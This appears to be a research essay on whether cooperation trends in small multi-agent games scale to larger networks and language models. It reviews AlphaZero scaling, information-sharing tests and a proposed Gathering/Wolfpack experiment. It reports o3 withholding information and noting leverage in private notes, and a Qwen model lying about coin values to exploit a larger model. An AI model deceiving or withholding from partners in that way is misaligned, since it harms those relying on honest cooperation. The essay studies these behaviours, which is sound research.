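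Average cooperation rates can hide differences that appear when models know which round is the last. Most of Affonso's cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, and GPT-4.1 dropped from 47% to 1.5%. These models behaved like the automata that have just enough states to time when they defect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in round nine and 57% in round ten. It is hardly a less capable model, so the ability to count rounds does not by itself make a model defect in the last one. Affonso cannot tell whether Opus was committed to cooperation for its own sake or did not reason backwards from the end.

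The results from CoopEval, the shared-resource games and the different group sizes fit the idea that whether a stronger player cooperates more depends on the game. The results for OpenAI's Mini models and Google's Flash models do not fit it, because their trends went in opposite directions in the same games. The results for the three Granite models do not fit it either, because their behaviour changed direction twice within one game. Training outside the game can give a language model habits strong enough to override the incentives in the prompt.

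## What would justify extrapolating from small games

If training can override a game's incentives, a trend measured in small networks does not carry over to large systems automatically. Anyone who wants to extrapolate from Gathering or Wolfpack to much larger systems would need five things:

1. A curve, fitted to small networks, that correctly predicts how larger ones behave.
2. Knowledge of where that curve breaks down.
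3. A measurement that separates players that cannot cooperate from players that could and do not.
4. A rule that predicts whether larger networks will cooperate more or less in games that played no part in finding the rule.
5. A similar training process and similar incentives in the large system.

Researchers have met some of these requirements for other quantities, such as playing strength, but apparently not for the effect of network size on cooperation.

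### A curve that predicts larger runs

Zheng and colleagues extrapolated successfully in their forecasts for Starpilot and Craftax. Their rating ranks agents by who scores higher on the same levels. It is a version of the Elo rating from chess, in which a gap of 400 points means the stronger agent's odds of winning are ten to one.

In the runs used for the fit, ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in computation. The researchers extended these lines to runs with 10 and 100 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit:

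| Game | Computation beyond the fit | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 | +5.8 points |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6.4 points |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11.4 points |

The last column converts the rating gap into a win rate. In the largest runs, an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one about 61% of the time, whereas a perfect forecast would give 50%. Both forecasts were about 80 points too high, or roughly a sixth of the improvement the lines predicted over that range. These are good forecasts, but the errors nearly doubled between the first test and the second.

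The forecasts covered a hundredfold increase in computation but only a seven- to eightfold increase in the predicted best network size, because most of the extra computation went into longer training.

Since the average score extrapolated so much worse than the rating, researchers might try turning the beam-use rate into a rating too, by running two players from the same starting positions and recording which one fires more. This would rank players by aggression, but it would not show whether the most aggressive one fires on 3% of steps or on 30%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own ratings, which are meaningful only relative to the other agents compared.

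Their fits also leave out the smallest budget in Craftax, because the favoured network size switches from larger to smaller and then back. Someone who saw only the first switch would have concluded that more training favours smaller networks.

### Where the curve breaks down

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learns board games by playing against itself, uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained versions of it on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They varied the width of the hidden layers from 4 to 256 units and trained each configuration six times.

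Playing strength rose as a power of the number of parameters. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player with N₁ parameters can expect this score against one with N₂:

E = 1 / (1 + (N₂/N₁)ᵃ)

The exponent a was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent would therefore score about 65%, and one with ten times as many about 88%.

The curve flattened at the largest sizes because the players there were already close to perfect. Neumann and Gros compared their Connect Four players with a program that plays perfectly, and those on the flat stretch were within 10 rating points of it. If the curve applied to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, those systems would have played better with networks up to a hundred times larger. But Go, chess and shogi are much bigger games, and DeepMind used a different type of network, so Neumann and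 Gros left open whether the curve applies.

A regular curve can reverse, as it did in two other board games, Checkers and the seed-capturing game Oware. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained players whose strength first rose steadily with network size, then fell as networks grew further. These players had not reached perfect play, since Oware players trained with other settings achieved higher ratings.

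The likely explanation is how often each position comes up in play. AlphaZero's networks fit common positions better than rare ones. In Connect Four and Pentago, players keep adding pieces, so the number of possible boards grows with each move and any given late position rarely recurs. In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces until one side has none left, so many different games end on the same few, nearly empty boards, which become some of the most common positions in the training data.

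The larger Oware networks evaluated late positions better than the smaller ones did, but early positions worse. Accuracy matters more in early positions, because a good opening depends on the network's evaluations, while on a nearly empty board the search can find the best move without much help from the network. The largest network improved on early positions at first and then got worse at them as training continued.

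Neumann and Gros suggest that late positions are less easily forgotten because their value hardly changes during training. The game is almost decided by then, whereas the value of an opening changes as the players improve. Their account is incomplete, because removing late turns from the training data did not fix the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in Checkers.

Such breaks also occur outside board games. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that scaling laws do not always carry over to other network designs and training methods. In some of the studies, performance got worse before it improved.

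The AlphaZero results don't give us a scaling law for cooperation, because in all four board games one player's gain is the other's loss, which leaves no cooperation to measure. In Gathering, a stronger player might collect more apples by shooting its rival or by picking faster, and a curve of playing strength wouldn't show which.

The explanation for the reversal in Oware may still matter for Gathering, where players also shape their own training data. Once they learn to attack, each spends more time alone on the map and gets less experience of sharing it. Researchers could check whether larger networks forget how to share.

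### Telling inability from unwillingness

A scaling curve for cooperation would be misleading if its metric counted incompetent players as uncooperative. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests language models in a way that partly separates incompetence from failure to cooperate. Ten copies of a model worked together for 20 rounds. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of them held by other copies. On its turn, a copy could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks. There was no penalty for sending information, and the sender kept it too. Every copy was prompted to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

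This is not a social dilemma. A copy that withholds information earns no more than one that shares it, so neither greed nor fear can explain a refusal. A simple program that always requests, sends and submits as soon as possible completed 204 tasks, which served as the benchmark. The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time:

- With automated requests, software asks for every missing piece. The models decide whether to send what others request, and when to submit. A low score points to withholding.
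- With automated fulfilment, software answers every request truthfully. The models decide what to request and when to submit. A low score points to poor execution.

All scores are percentages of the benchmark:

| Model | No automation | Automated requests | Automated fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
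| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 94.9% when software supplied the information. It reached only 15.2% when software made the requests instead, so a failure to request information was not the main obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the benchmark with automated requests, so its copies shared almost everything they had to. Gemini 2.5 Flash also shared readily, but it was bad at requesting what it needed.

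Other evidence supports this interpretation of o3. About 39% of the private notes it wrote before acting mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When senders received a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they sent, o3's output nearly tripled. Partial withholding was enough to do a lot of damage because each task needed four pieces. When requests were automated, o3 answered about 62% of them. If each answer were independent, all four pieces would arrive at the first attempt only about 15% of the time.

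The case against o3-mini is weaker. Its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when its requests were automated, a change that should only have helped. Its notes almost never mentioned withholding, and the bonus raised its output by only a fifth. With automated requests, it also submitted 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95%. The extra requests may have confused it, so this condition does not measure willingness alone. o3 also left more than half of its ready tasks unsubmitted, but submitting them all would have raised its score to only about 36%.

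Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16, p = 0.71) between the models' scores without automation and their general capability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78. This rules out a near-perfect relationship in either direction, though more capable models could still cooperate much more or much less. The study would have needed about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The scores without automation also mix skill with willingness, so the scores with automated requests would have been a better choice for this comparison.

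### A rule that works in new games

The threshold explanation is that a larger network lets agents learn the harder behaviour. It fits Gathering and Wolfpack, but Leibo and colleagues based it on those two games. A convincing test would be to predict the direction of the size effect in other games before running them.

The closest example concerns the number of agents, not the size of their networks. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, wanted to predict whether mechanisms such as gossip would still work in larger populations. Leaving aside interactions between different sources of information, their formula is

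E(N) = Σⱼ qⱼ(N) × Δⱼ(N)

where E is the mechanism's effect on behaviour in a population of N agents, qⱼ is how often information from source j reaches a decision, and Δⱼ is how much it changes that decision. In one simulation, the victim of a selfish act told four randomly chosen agents about it. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions that gossip reached fell from 75% to 1.3%, and its effect almost disappeared. The agents still responded to gossip in the same way when they heard it. A public record, which everyone could see, preserved the effect.

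Wu and Xiao also recorded predictions before running a cooperation program that others had written. They predicted that an effect would change sign between 20 and 40 agents, and all 20 of their predicted values matched the results. The program is deterministic, so the match confirms that they analysed it correctly but is not a statistical test. They also predicted that one language model would respond the same way whatever population size the prompt stated, but its behaviour changed sharply when the prompt gave the share of agents who had complained. They reported this failure and narrowed their claim. They kept the record of predictions themselves, so no independent registry confirms what they predicted or when.

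For network size, researchers could take a new game, measure how large a network has to be to learn each behaviour separately, and calculate which behaviour earns more reward. They would then publish which way they expect network size to shift behaviour before training players on the full game. One correct prediction would be weak evidence, since a guess has an even chance of being right. Five correct predictions out of five would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. Someone else should choose the games, because a researcher who believes in the rule may pick easy cases.

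A rule based only on the game would still fail for OpenAI's and Google's cheaper models, because their trends went in opposite directions in the same games. The rule would also have to account for how developers trained the models.

### Similar training and similar incentives

The default 2017 network had about 34,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters has about 200,000 times as many, and one with 120 billion has about 3.6 million times as many. No reinforcement learning forecast discussed here covers a range nearly that large.

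Some findings from small networks hold at this scale, though. Small networks that learn a repeated prisoner's dilemma independently tend to end up defecting. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in a similar way, rewarding each player only for its own points. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game of dividing items, and a game of dividing coins in which the players exchange messages first. All of them ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma they had started out more cooperative, but training removed the difference.

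The finding carried over because the learning method and the incentives were similar. It describes how independent learning affects players, but Piche and colleagues did not test whether larger models became greedier than smaller ones.

The same model behaved differently when its incentives or learning method changed. In the coin game, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model earned 27.5 points each per round after training on their own rewards, and 49.9 after training on the sum of both players' rewards. With Advantage Alignment, a learning method that takes into account how a player's actions affect its partner's interests, copies of the model earned an average of 2.96 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma instead of 1. Two of eight training runs with this method still ended in greedy play.

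Training also mattered more than size in another test. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a fixed opponent with 120 billion parameters running at low reasoning effort. The smaller model sometimes lied about which player valued the coins more, and the larger one accepted its proposals.

Even Gathering can give a different result when the incentives change. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to play it. When they received feedback on equality and other group outcomes as well as the average reward, their programs divided the map into territories and never attacked. This does not refute the 2017 trend, because all ten players ran the same program and the models' goal was to raise the average reward, which shooting another player would only have lowered. In 2017, each player learned only from its own apples, so it could gain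 by removing a rival.

With language models, matching the formal incentives may not be enough to justify extrapolating. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the best strategy unchanged, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages (2026)* reports that doing so changed the behavior of six models. The share of players that defected in every round was 21.3% at the smallest payoffs and 8.9% at payoffs 100,000 times larger.

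### A better Gathering and Wolfpack experiment

A new version of the 2017 experiment could meet the first four requirements for small networks. The two hidden layers would be 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 1,024 units wide. A network of the 2017 type with w units per layer has w² + 1,018w + 8 parameters, so these would range from 8,216 parameters to about 2.1 million. The researchers would fit their curves to the six smaller sizes and use the largest to test the forecast.

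The researchers first tune the learning rate and batch size separately for each network size, using solo versions of the games. They then test each skill on its own. In one test, the player earns points for tagging a target that follows a fixed route. In the other, a wolf earns points only for reaching the prey together with a scripted partner. The results show how large a network must be to learn each skill reliably, and the researchers use them to predict at which sizes behaviour will change in the full games.

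The main runs use three levels of apple scarcity in Gathering and three group bonuses in Wolfpack. At each setting, the players train with and without an aid, which is automatic aiming in Gathering and a scripted partner that waits by the prey in Wolfpack. Two further sets of runs also test the explanation. One pairs 16-unit networks with 256-unit networks, and the other uses reversed Gathering, in which apples ripen only while the players stand apart, so that sharing is harder than attacking.

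| Part of the study | Calculation | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 24 combinations × 3 runs × 7 sizes × 2 games | 1,008 |
| Skill tests | 20 runs × 7 sizes × 2 skills | 280 |
| Main runs | 20 runs × 7 sizes × 2 games × 3 settings, with and without the aid | 1,680 |
| Mixed pairs | 20 runs × 2 games × 3 settings | 120 |
| Reversed Gathering | 20 runs × 7 sizes | 140 |
| Total | | 3,228 |

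If each run took about seven minutes, as in the SocialJax version of Coins, the whole study would take about 16 days on one GPU. Even if the runs took ten times as long, eight GPUs could finish in about three weeks.

In Gathering, the main measure is how often players remove their rivals, with shots, hits and apples recorded separately. For each size, the researchers also report the share of runs in which players learn to attack. With scarce apples, a suitable curve for this share might be

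p = 1 / (1 + (w₀/w)ᵏ)

where w₀ is the width at which half the runs produce attackers and k sets how steeply the share rises. With the earlier invented figures (10% of runs at 10 units and 60% at 40), the curve predicts about 95% at 160 units and more than 99% at 1,024. It flattens because a share cannot exceed 100%, so even a successful fit would predict almost no further change in larger networks. The 1,024-unit runs test whether the share really stays flat or falls, as playing strength did in Oware.

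Before the main runs, the researchers register their predictions with an independent body. If the threshold explanation is right, size should matter in the main runs only where the harder behaviour pays and the players have no aid, and larger networks should attack less in reversed Gathering. Different results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The size trend appears without the aid and disappears with it | The difficulty of the behaviour explains the trend in that game |
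| The trend remains with the aid | Larger networks have another advantage, such as learning that an attack pays off later |
| No trend appears at any size | The 2017 gap probably came from the settings, the length of training or chance |
| Small networks attack more when their partner is large | Part of the trend is a response to the partner |
| Larger networks attack less in reversed Gathering | The explanation can predict the direction in a new game |
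| The 1,024-unit networks fall outside the predicted range | The curve fails even for a network about six times larger than any in the fit |

If the predictions held, they would justify forecasts for similar networks in similar games, but the largest network in the study would still be more than 3,000 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter language model. To test language models directly, researchers could write text versions of both games and train several sizes of one model family on them, rewarding each player for its own points as Piche and colleagues did. A language model could attack by naming its target, so aiming would no longer be hard. If the threshold explanation is right, there should then be no size trend in Gathering, unless the designers made attacking hard in another way, such as by requiring a long calculation to locate the rival.
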